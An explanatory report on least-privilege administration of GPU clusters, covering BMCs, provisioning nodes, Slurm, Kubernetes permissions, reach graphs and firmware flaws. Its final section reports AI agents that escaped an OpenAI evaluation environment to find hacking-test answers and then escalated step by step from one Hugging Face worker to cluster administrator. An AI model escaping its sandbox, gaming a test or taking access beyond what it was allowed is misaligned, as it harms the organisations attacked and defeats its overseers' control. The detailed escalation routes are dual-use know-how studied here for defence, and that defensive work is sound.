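# Least-privilege administration of GPU clusters and the reach of compromised administrator accounts

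## What manages a GPU cluster, and why it needs so much power

A GPU cluster is a group of servers, each with several graphics processors, that share a fast network and can work together on one computation. Companies and universities use these clusters to train and run AI models, and the largest have more than 100,000 GPUs. Nobody manages that many machines by hand, so special systems install, configure, schedule, monitor and repair them. These systems form the cluster's management plane, which is distinct from the jobs the cluster runs. An administrator is a person or program with the right to change the management plane. Least-privilege administration means giving each administrator only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as the task needs them. Its purpose is to limit the damage when someone steals a credential, such as an administrator's password or key.

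Ordinary maintenance gives an idea of how large that damage could be. NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Security Hardening*, a setup guide for the company's GPU systems, includes a one-line network test that runs on all 18 servers of a rack. A rack of this design holds 72 GPUs, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), that company's account of training its first open model. The line consists of the name of a group of machines and the command to run on them. The guide's command is harmless, but an administrator could replace it with a shutdown or a disk wipe, and could send it to other racks by changing the group name.

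### Beneath the operating system

The lowest layer is the baseboard management controller, or BMC, a separate computer on each server's main board with its own processor and firmware. It runs independently of the server's operating system and, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) notes, works even when the server is off. An administrator can use it to switch the server on and off, open its console remotely, change hardware settings and install new firmware (InfoQ, 2026). A BMC does not normally show the files on a server's disks, but someone who controls what the server boots from can start their own operating system and read any unencrypted disk.

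Neal Ziring of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, has warned that intruders can use this firmware to control a server while bypassing the usual security tools, which run inside the operating system, a layer above the BMC. For the same reason, reinstalling the operating system may not remove an intruder. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in this kind of firmware and nine working exploits, all from the company's own attack researchers.

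Administrators reach the BMCs over an out-of-band network, which is separate from the ordinary one and still works when a server has crashed. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a Korean cluster with 504 GPUs, describes physically separate networks for management, storage and training traffic. The operators separated them to keep the three kinds of traffic from slowing each other down. This also improves security, provided that training jobs have no route to the BMCs.

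The provisioning head node, one layer up, installs operating systems on all the other nodes, or machines, in the cluster. It stores an image, which is a master copy of the operating system, for each category of machine. When a node starts, its firmware requests a system over the network and the head node sends the right image. An administrator can therefore sometimes repair a node's corrupted software just by restarting it, or update a thousand nodes by editing one image. The head node usually also has access to root, the unrestricted account on a Linux machine, on every node it installs. That access lets whoever controls the head node read or change any file on those nodes. They can also stop all the nodes by supplying an image that does not boot. If an intruder alters an image, each node that uses it picks up the change the next time it installs, so the intruder does not need to attack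 the nodes directly.

### Slurm and Kubernetes

Users normally submit jobs to a scheduler, usually Slurm on research supercomputers, rather than starting programs on the nodes themselves. A user submits a script and a request, such as 512 GPUs for two days. Slurm's central controller queues the job until enough nodes are free, and then a Slurm program on each node starts it under that user's account. This Slurm program runs as root so that it can start jobs under any user's account.

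A Slurm administrator can read the record of who ran what, cancel any job, reboot nodes, and drain them, which means letting their current work finish and sending no more. The administrator can also edit the short scripts that run with root rights before and after each job. An intruder would probably value these scripts most, since one changed script spreads by itself as jobs start and finish. Slurm can also control the boundaries between users. On Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI supercomputer, a privileged Slurm component configures each node's access to the high-speed network (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*). Those settings determine which programs may use the network and which isolated part of it they may join.

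Kubernetes comes from the commercial cloud and runs containers, which are programs packaged with the files they depend on. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts, and it holds one container or a few that share a network address. A namespace is a named group of pods and other objects, and each team often has its own. A secret is an object that stores a password, key or token for pods to use. A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person. Kubernetes keeps all of these as records in a database behind a single interface, the API server, and nearly every administrative action is a request to that server to read or change a record.

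Administrators specify the state they want a cluster to be in, and Kubernetes starts and stops pods until the cluster matches it. One kind of specification, the DaemonSet, calls for a copy of a pod on every node. Operators use it to install a monitoring agent across thousands of machines, and anyone else with permission to create a DaemonSet can install malicious software just as quickly. The most powerful role is cluster-admin, which permits every action on every object. Its holder can read every secret, replace any program, or delete a namespace with everything in it. Several narrower permissions give nearly as much power.

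Many sites now run both Slurm and Kubernetes. Watson and colleagues set aside a group of Slurm's nodes for Kubernetes and still expect Slurm to schedule the largest jobs. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) calls for closer integration, with each scheduler able to borrow GPUs that the other has left idle. Sharing makes sense for hardware this expensive, but it also gives two sets of administrators power over the same machines.

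The management software can run on different machines from the ones it manages. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a supercomputer whose operators put the Kubernetes control plane, meaning the API server and its supporting programs, on virtual machines outside the supercomputer. The control plane had no unplanned downtime after its creation in September 2025, even when the supercomputer itself was stopped several times for maintenance. This separation would also let an intruder in the control plane remain there after every GPU was switched off. NVIDIA's design goes further and uses two Kubernetes clusters, one of them only for services that need the out-of-band network.

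### Drivers, accounts and checkpoints

Each node also runs a GPU driver, the software the operating system uses to control the GPUs. Part of the driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can access all memory on an ordinary machine. Someone who can replace the driver can therefore read a running job's data and model, or halt the job.

Monitoring agents differ greatly in what they can do. Lablup's cluster has four nearly harmless ones on each node, which report temperatures, memory errors, network traffic and similar data every 30 seconds. By contrast, ByteDance's fault-repair system, ByteRobust, can in practice rewrite the training job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent inside every training pod that can record which function each process is executing, and a controller outside the job that can stop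 its processes, replace its code while the pods stay in place, or roll the code back to an earlier version.

The identity provider is the service that stores a cluster's users, their groups and the ways they log in. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes one on a small Austrian cluster. It is the only place where the team manages accounts, group memberships and public keys for remote login, and everything else on the cluster reads them from there. When somebody leaves, a single change removes them, but an administrator of the identity provider can just as easily join any group or add a new login key to a colleague's account. A failure of the service can also stop work. The team decided against hosting it on an outside server because a long enough break in the connection would have blocked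 all new logins.

Finally, the cluster stores checkpoints, which are saved copies of everything a training job needs in order to resume: the model's parameters and the working state of the algorithm that adjusts them. Reflection AI saved 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps during pretraining, and 14.5 terabytes every second step in a later stage. Most of that data is working state. A thief would want the model's 501.3 billion parameters, which would fit in about one terabyte at two bytes each. A storage administrator can copy them without using a GPU, and can destroy weeks of training by deleting the checkpoints. The storage can't be isolated from the cluster, because the job has to load a checkpoint every time it restarts. On Lablup's cluster, these restarts read checkpoints and training data at about 230 gigabytes per second.

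### One fault stops everything

A cluster manager needs this power to recover from failures. In ordinary large-scale training, every GPU works on its share of a step, then they all exchange results before the next step begins, so if one process dies, the others wait. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) notes that a single failed process can idle a job that occupies thousands of healthy GPUs. Recovery means finding the fault, repairing or replacing the machine, and restarting from the last checkpoint.

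The most quoted interruption count is still from Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating cluster reliability, calls all 466 failures, but 47 were planned stops. Lablup correctly counts 419 unexpected interruptions. More recently, Reflection AI's pretraining run needed 103 recoveries in 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts, assuming eight GPUs per server for Meta's recurring job.

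| Run or cluster | GPUs | Count | Average gap | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, pretraining | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days | 5.1 hours | 0.8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.6 hours | 0.3 |
| Lablup, whole cluster | 504 | 17 failure events in 55 days | 3.2 days | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, as history | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 0.5 |

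The four rows measure slightly different things, so the differences between them mean little. But the rates are of the same order of magnitude, and operators of a cluster with several thousand GPUs should expect a problem every few hours.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Scaling up their own 32,000-GPU rate would give about 50 minutes, so the estimate implies that failures grow faster than the number of machines. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44% of the time. Their method raises that share to 80% by restarting only the affected part of the job while the rest continues. Both percentages would be lower if restarts had to wait for an engineer to wake up, log in and read the error messages.

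So software does the repairs, and how drastic they are depends on the fault. NVIDIA's driver reports each fault with a numeric code, and Lablup's system matches the code to a response. For some memory errors, it restarts the job on the same machine. The prescribed response is a GPU reset for a fault in the links between GPUs, and a reboot of the whole server for a GPU that has dropped off its server's internal connection. In both cases, the system isolates the node and moves the job to a spare. Reflection AI's system escalates from a software reboot to turning the power off and on, and finally to handing the machine to the vendor. A repaired node must then pass a stress test of at least two hours before it returns to service. Some faults require new firmware. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug locked a number of solid-state drives into read-only mode, and permanently fixing such a bug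 requires updating every drive of the same model.

If a job hangs and the cause is unclear, ByteRobust's controller deliberately removes a whole group of machines, typically eight, although only one or two are likely to be faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this because diagnosing the fault first would leave nearly 10,000 GPUs idle. The approach kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of the time. It also gives a program standing permission to remove healthy machines from production, so an intruder with that program's credentials could remove machines in a way that looked routine.

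In the best available count, from Reflection AI, software alone resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures in a training stage on about 10,500 GPUs. In the pretraining run, the median time from failure to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, though the job took most of an hour to regain full speed. Lablup also found that automatic recovery succeeded more often than manual recovery. Its software retries a failed job repeatedly, and a third of these chains of retries succeeded, compared with one in eight manual recoveries, but there were only 12 chains, with 73 attempts in total.

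The software still cannot handle some faults. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. Reflection AI kept two people on call throughout its run. These people need deep access when such faults occur. That is a fair argument against removing the access altogether, but it only weakly supports leaving it on all year.

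The case for broad automatic rights is also weaker than the failure rates suggest. Kim and colleagues report that restarting a job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in ByteDance's large jobs and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU cluster. Those figures are too far apart to plan around, but even the lower one means that more than a fifth of repairs require only the right to restart a process. Some identity must be able to cut the power and install firmware, though it does not have to be the one that restarts jobs.

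### Who is asking, and what they may do

An identity is the access system's record of a person, program or machine. Each request to the management plane must pass two checks. Authentication establishes which identity is making the request by testing a credential, such as a password, key, certificate or token. Authorisation then determines whether that identity may do what it requests. A thief with a valid credential passes authentication because the system can test the credential but not who holds it. The identity's permissions then limit the damage the thief can do.

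NVIDIA's guide gives an example that handles both authentication and authorisation with one command. By default, only root can use kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes. To give a colleague access, an administrator runs a setup command with the colleague's name and a role. The command creates a certificate to authenticate the colleague and attaches the role to authorise them. Oddly for a guide to hardening, the example uses the cluster-admin role.

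Three kinds of identity make these requests. An ordinary user can submit jobs, read their own files and cancel their own work, and little else on a well-run cluster. A human administrator can change the management plane. There are usually few administrators, and the system can require each to confirm a login with a phone or hardware key. A service account may have the same rights as a human administrator, but it belongs to a program that runs around the clock with nobody present to confirm a login. Its credential must therefore be stored where the program can read it. By default, Kubernetes puts a service account's token in a file inside the pod, where an intruder who takes over the program can also read it.

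Most of the repairs described above, and much else, run under identities of this third kind. On the Austrian cluster, the program that loads AI models starts all of them under a single trusted service account, through a container system that runs as root. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues refused to give users' jobs the same access to the container system, reasoning that it is equivalent to root access on the node.

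Tight limits on such accounts can also cause outages. During a Reflection AI training run, the credentials that one program used to identify itself to surrounding systems expired, and the job crashed. The engineers wrote a fix that retried the failed requests, but they missed the release deadline and had to add it while the run was under way.

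## How far a compromised identity reaches

An intruder who steals a credential starts with one identity, but can often use it to read another credential, which gives access to more machines and more credentials. An identity's reach is everything it can read, change or stop, either directly or through other identities whose credentials it can obtain.

A directed graph gives an exact definition of an identity's reach. The graph has a point for each identity, machine, credential and store of data. An edge runs from A to B if whoever controls A can also get hold of B. On a cluster, most edges represent the ability to read a credential, run code on a machine or grant a role. The reach of an identity is the set of points that someone can get to from it by following any number of edges.

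A list of an identity's direct permissions can make a dangerous account look harmless because it omits the further access those permissions lead to. Suppose a monitoring program can read the secrets in one namespace, and one of those secrets is the password for the provisioning head node. The program has no direct permissions on any GPU node, but an attacker who controls it can reach all of them through the head node.

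The number of exposed services is another measure, and it counts entry points. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 36,872 BMCs answered requests from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out a password hash before any login, which lets an attacker test guesses offline. The count doesn't show what each BMC is connected to, and one exposed BMC on a network with a thousand others may matter more than fifty isolated ones.

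Damage is what an intruder actually does with the access. One exposed BMC displayed a ransom note whose author claimed to have encrypted the server's data. Someone had clearly got in and could have wiped the server, but nobody has confirmed that the intruder encrypted anything.

### What an algorithm can work out

In general, it is impossible to calculate who could eventually gain a given right. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer system as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something to protect, and each cell lists the row's rights over the column. A command checks certain cells for certain rights, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else permission to read it.

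"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell of the access table that did not have it before. The table can imitate a general-purpose computer so that the right appears only if the computer's program eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

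The undecidability result does not rule out analysing a particular cluster, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the proof of how hard that restricted problem is. The general problem remains undecidable even when deletion is banned.

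The take-grant model avoids the difficulty by fixing the commands in advance. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* sets out its four rules. If Alice has the "take" right over Bob, she can copy any of his rights. If she has the "grant" right over him, she can give him any of hers. She can also create new points in the graph and give up rights she holds. Alice can eventually gain a right over a file if somebody already has it and a suitable chain of take and grant edges connects that person to her. A program can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though users may create any number of new objects.

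This check assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates, which is reasonable for accounts the intruder already controls but overstates the danger for others. Bishop therefore gives a separate test for theft, in which nobody who held the right at the start gives it away.

The graph of reach is simpler still, because its edges are fixed. "Can grant this role" is itself an edge, so the graph already accounts for role changes the intruder hasn't yet made. A program follows every edge from the stolen identity and marks each point it reaches. This calculation is easy on a real cluster, but finding all the edges is hard, and any that the operators miss will make the reach look smaller than it is.

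### Chained logins in a real network

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, measured how far a compromised identity reaches in a large organisation. When someone logs in to a machine, the machine usually keeps a ticket in memory that lets it act for that person. An intruder who controls the machine can use the ticket on any other machine where the person is an administrator, and collect more tickets there. *Heat-ray* calls this an identity snowball attack. The researchers built a graph of 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, with about 4.5 million edges, from eight and a half days of records in March 2007.

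They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that every ticket disappeared immediately after login and that no login recurred. Even then, an intruder starting from a typical machine could reach over 700 others within a day.

The Heat-ray program looks for small sets of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the program learns which kinds of change are practical. In the first round, 78 changes reduced the number of dangerous machines from 981 to 453. Nine of the changes took administrator rights away from large groups, and the other 69 secured automated scripts that had been logging in to many machines with powerful accounts. After ten rounds, which took less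 than three hours, 41 dangerous machines remained.

Simpler rules did much worse with the same number of suggestions. Removing administrator rights from groups, ranked by their membership and the number of machines they administered, left 503 dangerous machines per 1,000. Restricting powerful accounts to logging in to one machine each left 776, and the two rules together left 240. An administrator who starts with the biggest accounts and groups can therefore miss many of the edges that matter.

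These calculations used the graph of one office network and are nearly 20 years old. A GPU cluster has fewer machines and different software, so the percentages there are unlikely to be the same. The mechanism carries over, however, because cluster tools also log in to many machines and leave credentials on them.

In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack on the internal network of a large company. SpecterOps (2025), which sells software for mapping these attack paths, describes a recent attack of this kind by a group called Storm-0501. The group kept stealing credentials until it had administrator rights over a whole Windows network. It then exploited weaknesses in the accounts that synchronise the network with Microsoft's cloud identity provider, and also took over the victim's cloud systems.

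### An invented cluster

This example uses a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each, or 8,000 GPUs. A researcher can run jobs under an ordinary account. The scheduler administrator can edit the scripts that run as root on every node. The provisioning head node installs all the nodes and stores the passwords of their 1,000 baseboard management controllers (BMCs). The identity-provider administrator can join any group, including those that administer the scheduler and the head node.

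Every night, an inventory program logs in to each node to record its hardware. Its account has no special rights on the GPU nodes, but it is an administrator of the head node because that was a quick way to let it save the results there. Each login leaves a reusable ticket in the node's memory. For now, this example assumes that the scheduler authenticates each node separately and that a node's operating system cannot control its own BMC.

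The table shows how many nodes an intruder could run code on as root and how many BMCs they could control. "After" means after the operators remove the inventory account's administrator rights on the head node.

| Starting point | Nodes, directly | Nodes in reach, before | Nodes in reach, after | BMCs in reach, before | BMCs in reach, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
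| Root on one node | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Scheduler administrator | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Provisioning head node | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Identity-provider administrator | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Someone with root on one node directly controls eight GPUs. Before the change, they can take the inventory program's ticket from memory, log in to the head node as an administrator, and send a new system image to all 1,000 nodes. The details are invented, but the intruders of July 2026 also started with one worker and gained cluster administrator access.

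The best edge to remove is the inventory account's right on the head node. The inventory program will still work without it, because the program needs only to write to one folder. Removing the right cuts the reach of a break-in on any of the 1,000 nodes from 8,000 GPUs to eight. If the operators instead stopped the scheduler administrator from editing the root scripts, a break-in on any node would still reach the whole cluster.

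The change also helps if someone steals the scheduler administrator's account. The thief can still control every node but no longer has a route to the BMCs, so operators can reinstall the nodes with less reason to suspect the firmware.

The identity-provider administrator has two separate routes to the nodes, one through the scheduler and one through the head node. Blocking only one would not contain the administrator, because the other would remain.

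The table leaves out lesser powers. A scheduler administrator without access to the root scripts could still cancel every job, and a researcher can read whatever the team keeps on shared storage.

### How many identities have the same reach

The danger also depends on how many people and programs hold the same rights. If each of k holders has an independent probability p of losing a credential to an intruder in a given year, the probability that none does is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 1% risk each, that is 26% with 30 holders and 4.9% with five.

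The risks are rarely independent. One phishing campaign may target the whole team, and one flawed tool may expose everybody's keys. For the same p, shared risk makes it less likely that at least one holder is compromised. If all 30 were always compromised together, the probability would be 1% instead of 26%. But after such a compromise, the operators would have to replace 30 credentials at once, perhaps without a trustworthy administrator to do it.

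The risk also depends on how many machines hold a copy of a credential. The inventory program in the invented cluster has one account, but it leaves tickets on 1,000 nodes. If each node independently had a 0.1% chance of a break-in during the year, the chance of at least one break-in would be 63%. Before the change, any of those break-ins could have given an attacker access to the whole cluster.

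### Modest permissions that can amount to full control

In Kubernetes, a role is a list of permitted actions, and a binding attaches the role to an identity. The official Kubernetes guide *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* identifies several permissions that let their holders gain more access than the role appears to give.

Permission to create pods is the most common of these, since almost everyone who runs jobs needs it. A new pod can load any secret in its namespace and run under any of the namespace's service accounts. If one of those accounts belongs to a powerful management program, the pod's creator gets that program's powers. If the namespace allows privileged pods, which have few of the usual restrictions, the creator can use one to take over the node it runs on. Creating pods is much less dangerous in a namespace that has only weak service accounts and forbids privileged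 pods.

An account with permission to list Kubernetes secrets can see their contents as well as their names. This risk is easier to overlook than that of permission to read secrets directly.

| Permission | Ordinary use | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonate | Act for another user, for example to check their access | Use the rights of any identity the permission covers |
| Bind | Give colleagues an existing role | Attach a role with rights the thief does not have, up to cluster-admin |
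| Escalate | Edit roles | Add rights to a role that the thief does not have |
| Request tokens for service accounts | Let a program log in | Obtain a valid token for a more powerful program |
| Create and approve certificate requests | Let users or components log in | Create a certificate in the name of a system component |
| Use the node proxy | Collect measurements from nodes | Run commands in every pod on those nodes |
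| Configure admission webhooks | Check or adjust new objects | Read new objects, and alter them before Kubernetes saves them |

Permission to use the node proxy is especially misleading. The proxy passes requests to the Kubernetes program on each node, and an administrator can grant access with the verb "get", which normally means read-only. But a "get" request can open a connection that carries commands, and these commands bypass Kubernetes' audit log and its checks on new objects. The Kubernetes project strengthened its warning about this in January 2026.

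The Kubernetes advice suggests that administrators work from a low-privilege account and impersonate a stronger one when necessary. This is a sensible way to prevent accidental changes, but it offers little protection if the low-privilege account is stolen, because the thief can impersonate the same identities.

A single permission can extend the reach of a compromised program. *RBAC and Security*, NVIDIA's document on AIPerf, its tool for measuring the performance of AI models, explains that the tool's worker pods used to have permission to create JobSets, which are groups of jobs that Kubernetes starts together. Anyone who compromised a worker could therefore run any container under the tool's service account. NVIDIA removed the permission. An intruder in a worker can still report false results for that worker's job and read much of the namespace's configuration, but cannot create anything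 or read secrets.

NVIDIA moved the wider powers to a separate program, the operator, which can create JobSets throughout the cluster. The guide justifies each of the operator's permissions by a specific task. But by the Kubernetes project's reasoning, anyone who compromises the operator can probably run code under any service account on the cluster. Separating the operator from the workers still makes sense, because there is one operator and there may be hundreds of workers, but the operator needs nearly as much protection as a cluster-admin account.

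An intruder who compromises one cluster can sometimes reach others as well. Some operators use one Kubernetes cluster, the management cluster, to create and delete others. Kubernetes' *Security Guidelines for Cluster API Users* recommends giving the management cluster separate networks, cloud accounts and certificate authorities from the clusters it manages. A certificate authority signs the certificates that a cluster accepts as proof of identity. If the management cluster and a cluster it manages trust the same authority, an intruder who steals the authority's key from the managed cluster can create an administrator's certificate for the management cluster.

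Slurm has a similar weak point in its usual authentication service, MUNGE. Every machine in the cluster stores the same secret key. When a user sends a request to Slurm, MUNGE uses the key to seal a message containing the user's identity, and the receiving machine uses its copy to check the seal. Anyone who can read the key can seal a message in the name of any user, including root. Ordinary users cannot read the key, but someone with root access on any node can.

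The invented cluster didn't have this problem because its scheduler authenticated each node separately. With MUNGE, someone with root on one node could pose as root to Slurm and submit a job to all the others, unless the operators had disabled root jobs. The reach of that one node would return to 1,000, whatever the inventory account could do. The operators can't delete the key, because the nodes need it to work with Slurm, so they have to prevent users from becoming root on any node.

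Write access to the boot image is another route to root on every node, though it may not look like an administrator's right. It may belong to a storage account or to a program that builds a new image each night. If a program builds the image, anyone who can edit the build instructions has the same reach as the head node once the nodes install the new image.

### Flaws in Slurm and in BMC firmware

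A software flaw can give an account a route to privileges that no administrator intended. In Slurm, a team can have a coordinator who manages its members and their limits. A flaw, CVE-2025-43904, allowed a coordinator to promote a user to Administrator. In the release notice for the corrected versions, Wickberg, chief technology officer of Slurm's developer SchedMD, attributes the flaw to a mistake in how the accounting system handled coordinators' permissions.

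The flaw let anyone with access to a coordinator's account stop the whole cluster, as an Administrator could. It did not by itself give anyone root on every node, because the scripts that run as root are files on the controller, and even an Administrator needs separate access to edit them.

SchedMD fixed the flaw in versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8 and 23.11.11. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) lists fixed packages for Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04 under extended support and lists 26.04 as not affected. A site that uses the older packages without that support may still have the flaw. CISA recorded no exploitation in a January 2026 assessment included in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

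Ubuntu gives the flaw a severity of 4.2 out of 10 and rates its effect on availability as "none", which seems inconsistent with an Administrator's power to cancel every job. Severity scores help operators decide what to patch first, but they are a poor measure of how far a compromised account can reach on a particular cluster.

An attacker could exploit the AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085, without an account. Many server makers use AMI's MegaRAC firmware in their BMCs. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, by Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, shows that an attacker could skip the login and create an administrator account. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on several machines, including HPE's Cray XD670, a GPU server. On the graph, every machine that could send a request to a vulnerable BMC therefore had an edge to it. An intruder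 could then attack other BMCs on the same network. Eclypsium warns that this could trap servers in endless reboots, but does not report that such an attack took place.

When Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, it knew of no attacks. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record, shows that CISA added it to the list of actively exploited flaws on 25 June 2025 and gave federal agencies until 16 July to respond. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. AMI has released a fix, but each server maker has to build it into its own firmware, and operators then have to take servers out of service to install it. A cluster may therefore remain vulnerable long after AMI releases a fix.

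Installing that fix is also no longer enough. Kerner, in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that in August 2026 the security researcher HD Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in BMCs and similar controllers from eight vendors, most of them unpatched. In a sample of internal networks belonging to customers of Moore's company, runZero, the new flaws raised the share of BMCs that an intruder could enter without cracking a password from roughly 12% to about a third. One flaw affects OpenBMC, the firmware used in NVIDIA's BlueField network processors and many other products. runZero disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws on 15 September in *Lights Out* (todb, 2026).

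Weak passwords add to the problem. Help Net Security describes a test of two BMCs at a US company that rents out GPU servers. The researchers recovered both passwords, which matched the factory format. The company closed the exposure after the researchers reported it.

Kerner also describes a channel through which root on a server can control that server's own BMC without a password. In the invented cluster, this channel was closed. If it were open, someone with root on one node could take over that node's BMC and try to get into the other 999 BMCs from there. If those shared a password or an unpatched flaw, the intruder would again reach all 1,000 nodes.

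### When an ordinary account is the worst case

Administrators' accounts are not always the most dangerous ones to lose. *Heat-ray* found its 981 dangerous machines in a random sample of machines in use, without singling out administrators' computers. Most accounts in the organisation studied had administrator rights on only a few machines, but an intruder could combine those rights to move through a long series of machines.

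On a GPU cluster, shared storage can let an ordinary account do great damage. Suppose a cluster's largest training job uses 800 nodes with 8 GPUs each, and every researcher on the project can write to its checkpoint folder. Even without root access on any machine, any of them could delete the checkpoints, or damage them subtly so that all 6,400 GPUs spend days training from a corrupted state. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's model training.

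Changing a checkpoint can also extend the researcher's reach. Some formats allow a file to include code that runs when a job loads it. If a colleague's job loads an altered file, the researcher's code runs under the colleague's account and can read whatever that account can read. Write access to a file is therefore an edge to every identity that will load the file without checking it.

Shared credentials have a similar effect. AIPerf's controller and worker pods use one service account, so each worker has every permission that the controller needs. SentinelOne's *GPU Device Plugins*, a security vendor's article, warns against using one powerful service account for unrelated jobs. It gives no figures on how often this leads to a break-in, but the reasoning is sound, because a flaw in the least important job would expose the permissions of all the others.

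Some administrators can do relatively little. An administrator who can only restart failed jobs can waste computing time but cannot read the model or change its checkpoints. A researcher on the same project may be able to do both.

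## From one worker to cluster administrator: the intrusions of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents took control of a data-processing program at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and within a day they had administrator rights on several of its clusters. The agents had left an evaluation environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to look for the answers to a hacking test. Agents in the same environment also gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own research systems. In both cases the agents found one credential after another, much as in the snowball attacks that *Heat-ray* modelled in 2009.

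The main account of the first intrusion is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that account's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The busiest day was 11 July, when the agent took 7,677 actions and obtained nearly every important credential, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI published a technical report on both intrusions in August.

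### Credentials within reach of one worker

The intruders started with no access to the cluster. They could upload datasets to the website with ordinary users' credentials they had found exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's worker programs would then process the uploads. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, according to OpenAI, a specially made dataset caused a worker to disclose its environment, the list of settings a program receives when it starts.

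Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) reports that the environment contained cloud keys and the password to an internal database. Delinea sells access-management software and so has an interest in the lesson, but it quotes Hugging Face's report at length. A flaw that only disclosed files had given the intruders credentials for production systems before they ran any code of their own.

Another flaw let them run code on the worker, where they found its service account token. This token let them send requests to the cluster's API server as the worker. *136 keys in one object*, an analysis by another vendor, Everywan, dates their reading of the token to 10:10 UTC.

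The intruders next obtained the credentials of the node, the machine the worker ran on. Cloud providers give a server a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's cloud account, and programs on the server can get temporary credentials for that role from a metadata service. Hugging Face had not blocked pods from using this service. The intruders used the node's credentials to identify themselves to Kubernetes as the node.

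A node has narrow permissions in Kubernetes, but it can request tokens for the service accounts of the pods it runs, because it has to deliver those tokens to the pods. One of these pods belonged to the storage driver, the program that connects pods to their disks. The intruders obtained 24-hour tokens for the driver's service account.

The storage driver had far more power than the worker. Its role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, and Hugging Face had no policy that rejected privileged pods. The Kubernetes project's guidance describes this dangerous combination. At 19:53, the intruders created a privileged pod and became root on its node. They eventually ran programs on eleven nodes. At 19:59, they also logged in to the internal database with the password from the worker's environment.

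None of these steps depended on what the cluster was for. A GPU cluster that runs Kubernetes in the cloud has the same kinds of service account tokens, node roles and storage driver credentials.

### One secret with 136 keys

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the intruders read the cluster's secrets, including one production secret that held 136 keys. Hugging Face, as quoted by Delinea, traces everything that followed that day and the next to this secret.

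Kubernetes grants access to a secret as a whole, so a program that needs one of the 136 keys can read all of them. Everywan argues that the damage from a stolen credential depends on the credentials stored beside it. That was largely true here, but splitting the secret into 136 parts would have helped only if Hugging Face had also restricted which programs could read each one. Otherwise, an intruder with permission to read every secret in the namespace could have read all the parts.

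Two of the 136 keys mattered most. The intruders first used the one for Hugging Face's VPN, a private network that connects the company's machines. Hugging Face had labelled the key for automated build systems, and the VPN let any device with that label reach the internal networks where the company builds and tests its software. The intruders enrolled a node at 21:23 and made 181 enrolments over the campaign.

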